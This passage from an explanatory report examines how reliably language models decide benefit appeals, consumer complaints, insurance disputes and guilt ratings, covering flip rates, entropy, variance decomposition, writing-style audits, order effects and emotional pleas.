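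The researchers used only small models that could run on their own machines, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, to protect the households' privacy. Each model read two households' answers at a time and chose which household should have priority. It did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, and the researchers combined its choices into a full ranking. They then repeated the procedure and compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

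| Households | Two Llama runs | Two DeepSeek runs | Either model and the official scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.16 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.07 |

DeepSeek's two rankings of young people were almost unrelated, so a young person's place in the queue would have depended on which run the agency used. The answers that most influenced the ranking also changed between the runs, and some answers that raised a household's priority in one run lowered it in the other.

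Two runs that produce very different rankings cannot both closely match a fixed score, which explains part of the disagreement in the last column. It does not explain all of it, because Llama's rankings correlated negatively with the VI-SPDAT in both runs for all three groups. The official scores are not ground truth either. Critics say the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. It also predicted poorly who had received intensive support. In pairs of single adults where only one had received it, the VI-SPDAT ranked the recipient higher 69% of the time, compared with about 62% for Llama. For families and young people, every ranking performed close to chance.

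In a separate experiment, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, most of them much larger, ten published pairs of household profiles and repeated each question ten times. Each model mostly gave the same answer when a question was repeated, but the models differed from one another. When the models saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the lower-risk household for intensive support in 6% of its decisions, while all the others tended to choose it. The low correlations in the table may therefore be largely due to small models reading long questionnaires. The 40% sample may also have lowered them, if each run drew different pairs.

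### What a flip rate can hide

Results such as "unstable on 43% of questions" and "changed at a rate of 5%" measure different things. Take a case with *n* equivalent versions, of which a model grants *k* and denies the rest. Two versions chosen at random get different decisions with probability

flip rate = *k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Suppose someone writes 36 versions of the missed-shift case, which make 630 pairs. If the model grants one version and denies 35, then 35 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 5.6%. If it grants 18 and denies 18, then 324 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 51%.

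Suppose an agency tests 324 cases, each in 36 versions, and finds an average flip rate of 5.6%. The model might have decided one version of every case differently from the other 35. Or it might have split evenly on 35 cases and decided each of the other 289 the same way in all 36 versions. Both patterns produce the same number of disagreeing pairs.

| Measure | One dissenting version in every case | 35 cases split evenly, 289 unanimous |
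|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Cases decided unanimously | 0% | 89% |
| Average entropy | 0.18 bits | 0.11 bits |

In the first pattern, every claimant runs a small risk of an odd result. In the second, about one claimant in nine has an even chance of either outcome and the others face no risk, so an agency that could identify the doubtful cases could send them to a referee. Ayyagari's results resemble the second pattern. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at an average rate of 4.9%, but the rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, which implies that it changed on roughly one item in eight.

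Entropy measures how evenly the decisions in one case divide. If a share *p* of the versions leads to a grant,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

with *H* = 0 for a unanimous case. It is 0 when the versions agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. A single dissent among 36 scores 0.18, nearly a fifth of the maximum, whereas its flip rate is only about a ninth of that for an even split. Entropy therefore gives more weight to rare dissents.

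The share of unanimous cases is easy to understand, but it depends on how many times each case is run. If a model departs from its usual decision 2% of the time, two runs will disagree about 4% of the time, but 20 runs will fail to be unanimous about 33% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's percentages come from 20 runs and the Opus 4.8 result comes from eight, so the two are not comparable. Their percentages are also not flip rates, because a question that a model answered 19 to 1 counts as unstable even though only 10% of the pairs of answers disagree.

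### Opposite changes that cancel out

An agency that measures only the net shift, the difference in approval rates between two ways of describing the same cases, can miss inconsistent decisions. Suppose a model decides 200 appeals twice, once in the employer's wording and once in the claimant's. Switching to the claimant's wording changes 20 denials to grants and 20 grants to denials. The number of approvals stays the same, so the net shift is zero, but 40 people, or 20%, received a decision that depended on the wording.

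Unlike the flip rate, the net shift can still suggest that one side benefits. If all 40 changes had gone from denial to grant, the flip rate would be the same, but the claimant's wording would have a systematic advantage. A high flip rate with no net shift towards any group fits the definition of arbitrariness.

Such cancellation occurs in practice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked ten systems whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. They sometimes showed the statement alone and sometimes among 16 others, without changing the contract or the correct answer. The small language model Qwen-3.5-4B changed nine of its 90 answers when the other statements appeared. Four changes corrected an error, four introduced one, and one replaced a wrong answer with another, so the model scored 68 out of 90 both times. Corrections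 and new errors occurred together in 22 of 30 comparisons across all the systems and three kinds of change to the request.

Totals can hide changes between runs in the same way. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same leading group of AI systems in all ten runs, even though it changed many individual verdicts. A benefits agency that tracked only its monthly approval rate could miss a lot of inconsistency.

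### Separating the wording from chance

The nine changed answers from Qwen-3.5-4B concerned six contracts. The model's answers on all six had also varied when Zhang and colleagues repeated an unchanged request, so the added statements may have had no effect. An experimenter can estimate how much of a flip rate comes from the wording by splitting the disagreement into variance components, one for each source.

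For a decision to grant or deny, let *p*ᵢ be the probability of a grant under wording *i*, and let *p̄* be the average over all wordings. Pick a wording at random, run the model, then do both again. The formula that Feng and colleagues use reduces in this case to

2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + 2 × variance of *p*ᵢ

The left side is the probability that the two decisions differ. The average on the right is the disagreement between runs on the same wording, and the variance term is the part due to the wording. Feng and colleagues also separately measure the effect of the order in which a model sees two options.

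Temperature affects this split, as the earlier example of a rewording that moved the probability of denial from 60% to 45% shows. At temperature 1, the total disagreement is 49.9%, of which 48.8 percentage points come from chance and 1.1 from the wording. Near temperature zero, the total is 50%, all of it from the wording.

Feng and colleagues observed a similar transfer in real models. They had Qwen3.6-27B choose between AI-written answers to 40 questions, using 48 prompts with the same meaning. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance component from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised the prompt component from 0.011 to 0.054. Overall, agreement between single runs on different prompts still rose from 57% to 71%.

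Too few repetitions can also make wording look more important than it is. Feng and colleagues sent a model identical texts under labels that marked them as different prompts, with two runs for each label. No prompt effect could exist, but a simple calculation gave one of 0.041. After they corrected for chance, the estimate was −0.005, effectively zero. In another comparison, the correction reversed which of two models appeared more sensitive to wording. A test that runs each of 36 versions once can show that a model gives different decisions, but not how many of them the wording caused.

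### Answers that are consistently wrong

In the contract study, Gemini 3.5 Flash received an identical request 12 times for each of 30 contracts. It gave the same answer all 12 times on every contract, but on five of them that answer was wrong according to the dataset's reference labels. When Zhang and colleagues varied the form of the request, the model's answer stayed the same on only 27 contracts, but its overall accuracy did not change.

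They then tested four systems on 93 further contracts, asking about one statement in each contract 12 times, in four different forms. Jev was the most consistent, giving the same answer all 12 times on 84 contracts, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on only 76 contracts, and six of those answers were wrong. Sonnet was therefore right every time on 70 contracts and Jev on 67. The difference is small for a sample of this size, but it reverses their order for consistency.

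In 13 of Jev's 17 constant errors, the contract did not mention the point at issue, but Jev answered that the contract contradicted the statement (eight times) or supported it (five times). Similarly, version E of the missed-shift case does not mention a written warning. A model that decided the case as if a warning had been given would deny benefits on every rewording of version E, with a flip rate of zero, even though the employer had not proved its case.

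## Changes of wording and writing style

People with the same grievance against a bank will word their letters differently. Vocabulary, grammar and politeness vary with age, schooling and income, but they are not material facts. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured how much such differences change the decisions of three AI systems on consumer complaints. The task is similar to deciding a benefit claim, because the system reads one person's account and decides whether that person should get a remedy.

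### One complaint in 36 styles

The complaints came from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three settings (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Their instructions were to change only the style and keep every fact, amount, date, allegation and request.

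Three systems then chose one of three outcomes for each text: no action, a non-monetary step such as correcting the customer's data, or money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each decided the texts it had rewritten, while Jev, the decision model that attaches a probability to each option, decided both sets. To compare Jev with the other two, Priest counted its output as an award of money when the probability of that outcome passed a threshold, which was set so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

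Priest explored 2,000 complaints, then wrote down the main hypotheses and the analysis before testing them once on 1,000 new complaints, or 72,000 rewrites. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from fitting their hypotheses to the results. The pre-registration covered the differences between groups of styles. The flip rates and the analysis of where the variation came from are exploratory because Priest added them after seeing the main results, although they also come from the 1,000 new complaints.

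### How often the remedy changed

| System | Decisions that awarded money | Flip rate between two styles | Complaints without a unanimous decision | Chance of losing an award in another style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.0–12.6% | 11% |

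The first three columns of figures are Priest's and concern whether the complainant received money. The last column is calculated from them. The flip rates look low partly because most complaints got no money in any style. GPT-4o-mini gave different decisions on 3.8% of pairs of versions, and in half of those pairs (1.9% of all pairs) only the first version got money. Since 8.6% of first versions got money, about 22% of those that did would have lost it in another style.

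Among the complaints on which GPT-4o-mini did not give every version the same decision, the average flip rate was about 26%, which corresponds to five or six of the 36 versions receiving one decision and the rest receiving the other. The disagreement was not spread evenly across complaints, nor was it confined to a few that were evenly divided.

Some of these flips would have occurred without any change of wording. When Priest submitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini again, it chose the same outcome 97.2% of the time. But chance probably explains less than half of the model's variation between styles. If the three possible outcomes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, its decisions on two styles of one complaint differed by 0.147 on average, and a 2.8% rate of change between runs could produce an average difference of at most 0.056. The rate of change between runs is not available for GPT-5-mini, which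 had the highest flip rate, so chance may account for more of its flips.

### Facts moved the decisions much more than style

A system could also be consistent by ignoring what people write. To rule this out, Priest used positive controls, which are changes to material facts that ought to alter the decision. GPT-4o-mini edited 200 of the complaints in several ways. One edit added a documented bank error with a specific loss. Another made the problem the writer's own mistake or the result of terms they had agreed to.

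All three systems responded strongly to edits that strengthened or weakened a complaint. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often on the strengthened complaints than on the weakened ones. On the scale from 0 to 2, the difference between strengthened and weakened complaints was 49 times the largest average gap between groups of styles for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

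These multiples are relative to a group average, in which opposite changes cancel out, so they do not measure stability. GPT-5-mini had both the largest multiple and the highest flip rate because its style effects cancelled out almost completely in the average while individual decisions still changed.

### Group disparity and arbitrariness

The systems gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status people. Remedies did not detectably differ between rural, suburban and urban styles. On the held-out complaints, the largest gap in the rate of monetary awards was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o-mini's awards to college and high-school styles, or about one extra award for every 210 complaints. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between GPT-4o-mini's awards to high-status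 and low-status styles.

The gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions between education and status groups were associated mainly with how the complaint was written, such as its vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and much less with what it alleged. The model did not need to identify the writer correctly for its decisions to vary with style. When asked about the writers, it labelled 96% of the texts "young" and 92% "college".

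The four-fifths rule, a common US screen for discrimination, requires one group's success rate to be at least 80% of another's. All three systems pass it comfortably. An agency that audited only for group disparity could therefore approve GPT-5-mini, even though it made different monetary decisions on more than a fifth of complaints when their writing style changed. Passing the screen also does not rule out adverse impact, because the federal guidelines that contain the rule say smaller differences may count.

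Disparity repeatedly affects an identifiable group, whose members could in principle compare outcomes and bring a claim, whereas arbitrariness can affect anyone, and each person sees only one decision. Priest cites an argument by the philosophers Creel and Hellman that arbitrariness matters morally in itself when one system makes decisions at large scale.

### What the variation came from

Two rewrites in the same style led to barely more similar results than two rewrites in different styles, which suggests that style itself was not causing the flips. Priest measured the distance between Jev's probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice, 0.091 when the two rewriting models each produced a version in the same style, and 0.092 when they wrote in different styles.

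Priest also split the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary award, within each complaint, into components:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which of the two models wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| The particular wording of one rewrite | 39% |
| Order of the options and variation between runs | 12% |
| Effects of style that appeared in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |

The second component may include some style effects that appeared in only one model's rewrites, because the design cannot separate these from ordinary paraphrase. Even so, most of the variation came from incidental wording, and hardly any from a stable preference for certain kinds of writer.

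The flip rates given earlier leave out the largest component because they compare versions that the same model wrote. Comparing versions across the two sets of rewrites would probably have produced more flips. Real complaints come from many writers, so the published rates may understate how often decisions on them would flip.

### Whether the rewrites kept the facts

A rewrite that turns "the bank made an error" into "I think the bank may have made an error" is not equivalent to the original, and a system may be right to decide it differently. Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, check for such changes by comparing all 36 versions of 40 complaints with the originals, without seeing the decisions.

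Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. The changes mostly concerned amounts, certainty, responsibility, or events and parties. The auditors agreed little better than chance about which rewrites were faulty (Cohen's kappa was 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the true rate of factual changes is uncertain.

Priest then excluded every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or whose dollar amounts did not match the original. About 30 of the 36 versions of each complaint remained. On these complaints, the flip rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. It should have dropped sharply if changed facts had caused most of the flips.

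This is good evidence that most of GPT-4o-mini's flips were not justified reactions to altered facts. The evidence is weaker for Jev, because the margin of error allows a reduction of up to 45%. The auditors may also have missed subtle changes. Both caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits in the positive controls, but a sentence about a documented bank error is easy to notice. The audit also covered only GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, not GPT-5-mini's, which produced the highest flip rate (6.3%).

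### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If the way complaints are written causes unequal treatment, an agency could rewrite each one in a standard style before deciding it. Priest tested this on 500 complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of each complaint in plain, polite English with the events in chronological order, then decided the rewritten versions.

Standardising the style of the texts reduced GPT-4o-mini's average education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. On the same standardised texts, Jev's age and education gaps reversed, and it slightly favoured the younger and less educated styles. Standardising style can therefore reduce bias in one system and create a new bias in another.

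Standardising the wording did not make individual decisions reliably more stable. The average difference between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be chance. Priest attributes this to the standardising rewrite being another paraphrase. Only 799 of the 55,800 standardised texts were word-for-word identical to another, so the 36 versions did not become one text. A majority vote over three standard styles lowered the monetary flip rate only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could also be chance.

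Standardising can also distort the record. The systems remained about as sensitive to the facts as before, but at least one auditor flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The texts became less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a person is vulnerable. In an unemployment appeal, a calmer paraphrase of "It had been a terrible night with my daughter" might hide a possible good cause. Priest recommends keeping the original text for the file and for any human review.

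### What the complaint results do not settle

According to the prompt given to the systems, banks typically find that 66% of complaints need no action, 31% need a non-monetary correction and 3% need a payment. These percentages came from the companies' own reports of how they had responded, not from independent findings about which complaints had merit. All the results depend on these percentages, since different ones could have moved the threshold for awarding money. The GPT models awarded money about three to four times as often as the 3% given in the prompt.

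Priest could measure unequal treatment but not error, because no statute governed the remedies and nobody established the right answer for each complaint. The styles were a language model's imitations of how groups of people write, not samples of real writing, and they did not include dialects or the English of second-language speakers. Both GPT models are small versions of older systems, so stronger models may behave differently.

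Unemployment decisions might flip either more often or less often than the decisions in this experiment. Approvals are much more common in unemployment cases than monetary awards were here, which leaves more room for disagreement. But statutory conditions, such as a written warning within twelve months, give a model a more definite test than a general instruction to decide whether the bank should pay.

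### Who tells the story

Priest's rewrites kept the complainant as the narrator. In an appeal, the worker and the employer each give an account, and a summary may then retell both in the third person. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this kind of change on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

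Another model altered the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that the conflict was the same in all of them. In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the original posts and changed the instructions to the judging models.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| **To the case description** | |
| Removing or adding a minor sentence, or changing a trivial detail | 7.5% |
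| Adding a short cue about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Changing the point of view | 24.3% |
| **To the instructions** | |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Removing the instructions and fixed list of verdicts | 55.0% |

(The system prompt is a separate field for an operator's standing instructions. In the last row, another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice, and some of the changes may be errors in that step.)

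The minor edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard it as largely noise because the models failed to give the same verdict in three identical runs on 8.3% of posts. That baseline is too high because it counts a post if any of the three runs differs, whereas the figures in the table compare one new verdict with the majority of three. One more identical run would depart from that majority on roughly 3% to 6% of posts. The evidence is clearest for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after the minor edits but was inconsistent across identical runs on only 3.9% of posts.

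Changing the point of view had an effect far above either baseline, but the cause is less clear. Retelling the post in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person", changed 27.3% of verdicts. A version that kept the first person but removed the forum's vocabulary still changed 21.3%, so much of the effect may come from losing the cues of a familiar kind of forum post. The judging models also received instructions adapted to each format, which could have contributed.

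The results suggest that a benefits agency should not assume a summary is neutral just because it keeps the facts. A summariser makes a similar change when it turns "I first rang my supervisor at 9.10" into "the claimant first telephoned the supervisor at 9.10". An agency could test for this by submitting version B of the missed-shift case and a third-person copy of it. A decision to grant or deny would probably change less often than the fault verdicts did, since 42% of the verdict changes after edits to the posts did not affect whether the narrator was to blame, and the forum had no statute to apply.

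The study did not retell the disputes from the other party's side, which would be the closest equivalent to comparing a claimant's account with an employer's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues that comes closer. In that work, models given opposing framings of disputes from the same forum affirmed conflicting moral perspectives in nearly half of cases. A benefits model with the same tendency would be especially unreliable if only one party had submitted an account.

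Claimants who defend themselves may also hurt their case. Adding a statement such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models blame the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often. People who appeal against a denial are likely to write something similar.

### How the question is put

Lawyers had earlier debated the other part of the prompt, the question itself. Hoffman and Arbel (2024) argued in *Generative Interpretation* that courts could use language models to estimate what a contract means, and that this could become "the new workhorse of contractual interpretation". In the same year Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over a trampoline. He reasoned that models trained on so much everyday text could predict how ordinary people use a word.

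Hoffman and Arbel tested robustness with 20 machine-written paraphrases. Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), used Claude 3.5 to generate 2,000 paraphrases for each of Hoffman and Arbel's five scenarios and found that several models' answers varied considerably. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, point out that some of these paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so they wrote their own variations by hand, changing only the form of the question, and applied them to many more cases.

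The test used 138 short insurance disputes, and an earlier study had collected about 30 human answers to each. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories", and the model must say whether ordinary speakers would include a GPS device that was in the car. Fifteen models answered each question in nine formats. Some formats reversed "yes or no" or offered lettered options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or was not covered. The correct answer to the underlying question was the same in all nine formats.

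Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same decision in all nine formats. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same decision in all nine on just five of the 138 disputes. On most of the others, seven or eight formats produced the same decision. These counts imply that GPT-4's decision differs between two randomly chosen formats about 31% of the time, compared with 44% for the instruction-trained version of Llama-70B. The Llama model's rate of "covered" decisions shifted by 46 percentage points when it had to agree or disagree that the person was not covered, rather than that the person was covered.

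Few officials would ask a model whether it disagrees that someone is not covered, and people also find that question confusing. The "yes or no" and "no or yes" formats rarely produced the one answer that differed from the rest. But confusing questions explain only part of the inconsistency. After Purushothama and colleagues removed the four most disruptive formats, answers to the remaining five still agreed on only 33% of items.

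The models also matched human opinion only moderately. Purushothama and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the share of people answering "covered" could be predicted from a model's probabilities (*R*², which runs from 0 for none to 1 for all). GPT-4 reached 0.60 in its best format, instruction-trained Llama-70B reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.5. Even with a cut-off chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always answers "covered". In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub and damaged a house. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage under a clause about water from an "internal source", but only 17% of people answered "covered".

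Most of these models were old, small or lightly trained, and the test recorded the probabilities for their first word, so they could not reason before answering. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was fairly robust to the format of the question, though its answers still differed from people's. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) conclude from both studies that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small ones but can still give implausible answers. The very large swings therefore should not be attributed to current models. But reasoning may not help with every change to the instructions. In the forum study, four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the order or placement of the instructions changed.

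### The claimant's text and the agency's instructions

An agency has little control over how people describe their cases, but it can write one prompt, test it and use it for every claim. Kruse (2026) proposes a "locked-prompt" tool of this kind for finding the ordinary meaning of statutory terms. In Kruse's experiment, GPT-4o simulated the 2,835 participants in a survey about the word "vehicle", and the distribution of its answers did not differ significantly from theirs. Locking the prompt prevents a judge or official from trying several phrasings until one gives the preferred answer, but it does not show that another reasonable phrasing would have led to the same result.

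A model's sensitivity to its instructions can cause equivalent cases to be decided differently when an agency changes those instructions, but not while they stay fixed. Suppose the agency changes its prompt in July to ask for an explanation before the decision. A claimant whose appeal was decided in June might have received a different decision in August, although neither the law nor the facts had changed. Test results from before July would also no longer apply to the system in use.

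Verdicts may change even when nobody edits the instructions. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same text from the user's message to the system prompt, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11%. A supplier could make the same move in a routine software update, so an agency that wants to lock its prompt also has to lock how the software assembles it.

The claimant's text cannot be locked in the same way. A form can ask for dates and events in separate boxes, but some conditions, such as good cause, still require an explanation in the claimant's own words. To measure the effect of that wording, an experimenter has to hold the instructions fixed and vary only the case description, as Priest did for each system. A separate test can then do the reverse. If both change at once, the experimenter cannot tell whether to revise the prompt or investigate how the model reads claimants'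 accounts.

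## Changes of order and irrelevant or emotional detail

An agency that always uses the same prompt still cannot control the order in which facts reach the model, or what else people put in their letters. In the missed-shift case, version C tells the events in reverse order and version D mentions repainted loading doors. A real claimant would be more likely to mention overdue rent. None of this should affect the decision. The order of evidence has measurably affected some models, but experiments on irrelevant and emotional detail have produced conflicting results.

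### Putting the incriminating evidence last

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of evidence order with simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case began with the charges, followed by a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, in either order. The model then rated the probability that the defendant was guilty, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the runs, it also gave a rating between the two blocks.

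The study included 720 trials with GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and 720 with GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) for each set of instructions. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) had already given the same cases to 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training, in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*. The table shows how much the average guilt rating rose when the incriminating evidence came last.

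| | Final rating only | Earlier rating as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Averaged over the two procedures, the effect of order was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. These are differences between raw averages. Random assignment gave the groups slightly different mixes of strong and weak cases, which makes the 0.23 in particular uncertain. Order had a statistically significant effect overall on both models and on people.

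Both models and the human participants therefore gave extra weight to whatever came last, a pattern known as a recency effect. Probability theory gives no reason for it. If *A* and *B* are two pieces of evidence, the probability of both is the same whichever one comes first:

*P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) = *P*(*B*) × *P*(*A* | *B*)

An early rating strengthened the order effect in all three groups. It moved people further towards the evidence they had just read. Their average rating fell from 4.54 to 4.00 when the exonerating evidence came last and rose from 5.38 to 5.77 when the incriminating evidence did. GPT-4o gave higher guilt ratings after an early rating in both orders, by 0.7 and 1.3 points. GPT-5.2 did so only when the incriminating evidence came last, by 0.3 points. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier answer. Replacing the early rating with a question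 unrelated to guilt could test this.

Three changes to the instructions failed to remove the order effect. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, one to take its time and reason carefully, and one to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. The instruction to prepare a justification increased GPT-5.2's effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. An agency that added this instruction to its prompt as a precaution could make its system less consistent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 left the pattern of ratings almost unchanged, so sampling does not explain the effect.

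The models had to reply with only a number, so they had no room to follow the advice to reason carefully. Bessis and colleagues deliberately ruled out written reasoning because the experiment was about intermediate steps and written reasoning would have added another. Their results are therefore limited evidence of how a model would behave if it listed the statutory conditions and checked each one before deciding.

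### From guilt ratings to appeals files

The finding is most relevant to appeals in which the parties contradict each other, as the principal and the teacher did in Harriet Bundley's case. One party has to testify after the other, and a transcript preserves that order. A model that drafts decisions from transcripts, as Nevada's tool does, could give the later testimony too much weight. Suttle and Lillis's trials are consistent with this concern, since reversing the order of two advocates' arguments changed some judge models' decisions more often than chance would explain.

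A benefits agency might also ask a model for a provisional view of a claim form and then for a final view once the employer has replied. In the experiment, a similar request for an early rating made order matter more.

A change in a model's rating changes the decision only when the rating crosses the threshold for that decision. Suppose an agency treats misconduct as proved when the rating reaches 5.5. If reordering the evidence moves the rating from 5.3 to 5.7, the employer wins the appeal instead of the worker, but a move from 8.0 to 8.4 has no effect on the outcome. Estimating how often decisions flip therefore requires knowing how many cases lie near the threshold, as well as the average shift.

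The experiment also doesn't show that a model would decide version C of the missed-shift case differently from the others. Readers of the Polish cases had to weigh conflicting evidence. The facts of the missed-shift case are undisputed and dated, so their order is less likely to affect the result, except perhaps on the question of good cause.

Reversing the two blocks also changed how far each one was from the question at the end of the prompt. The later evidence may therefore have counted for more because it came second or because it was closer to the question. Either would harm a claimant equally, but moving the question might help only if closeness to it was the cause.

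### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Emotional detail had almost no overall effect in a large experiment on rule-bound decisions. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, wrote nine cases about university grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage. Each case included explicit rules and facts that settled the answer. In one, the lender required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the correct decision was to refuse the loan.

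Each version of a case included either an emotional statement, such as a plea about losing a home, or a neutral text whose length was within 10% of the statement's. The emotional statements came in three strengths and in both fluent and fragmented prose. Eight models decided each version 20 times, producing 16,564 usable responses. The models included GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and some small open models, such as Llama-3-8B.

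The emotional statements changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The strongest pleas had no more effect than the mildest. Chun and Elkins also express the difference as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of favourable decisions with the two kinds of text. The size of *h* was 0.003. A rise in approvals from 35% to 50% would give an *h* of about 0.3, which is at the low end of the effects that Chun and Elkins cite for people. Those figures come from other experiments, including 48 studies of jurors told by a judge to disregard inadmissible evidence. A comparison with people deciding these nine cases would be more reliable.

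Not every neutral text was as irrelevant as the detail about loading doors in version D. One contained a request to apply the rules strictly, while the matching emotional text contained a plea for an exception. That contrast should have made a difference in decisions easier to find, so finding none strengthens the result. However, because both versions contained additional text, the comparison isolates the effect of emotion and cannot show whether adding irrelevant material in itself changes decisions.

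As a positive control, Chun and Elkins also changed a decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score from 672 to 700. The models gave the new correct decision in 82.2% of these trials. The rate was 97% to 100% for the loan and triage cases, but only 44% and 55% for two grade appeals that depended on documents. A model that often fails to respond to new evidence may ignore an emotional plea for the same reason, so the evidence of robustness is much better for the loan and triage cases than for those two appeals.

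Individual decisions still differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%). The emotional version received the better decision in 88 of these pairs and the worse one in 106. Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to chance, but chance may not explain all of them. In a second experiment at temperature zero, where sampling should play almost no part, the flip rate was 6.3%. That experiment used a somewhat different set of models, which may account for the increase, but its flips are more likely to come from the text. The emotional statements favoured nobody on average, but they may still have made some decisions more arbitrary.

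### Harder versions of the test

The models could have ignored the pleas only because the prompt told them to. The original rules declared hardship stories inadmissible, and the prompt kept those stories in a separate, labelled block. Chun and Elkins removed both features in stages and also tried cases from immigration law, more manipulative stories and borderline facts. In the table, a positive number means that the emotional statement led to more favourable decisions.

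| Version of the experiment | Change in favourable decisions (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction about the statement, which is headed only "applicant statement" | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Rules against hardship stories removed, statement placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Stories that another model wrote to be as persuasive as possible | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
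| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |
| Credit figures that barely meet the limits | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Borderline vital signs | −0.6 | −11.1 to +10.6 |
| Whether unfinished coursework shows "substantial progress" | +8.2 | −1.5 to +17.9 |

Chun and Elkins had decided to treat any effect within 3 points of zero as negligible. The main experiment easily meets that test. Some of the smaller experiments have estimates within 3 points but intervals that extend further, so they cannot rule out an effect that an agency would care about. Statistical power is also low for any single case. With 20 responses to each text, the experiment could reliably detect a shift for one model in one case only if it reached about 44 points.

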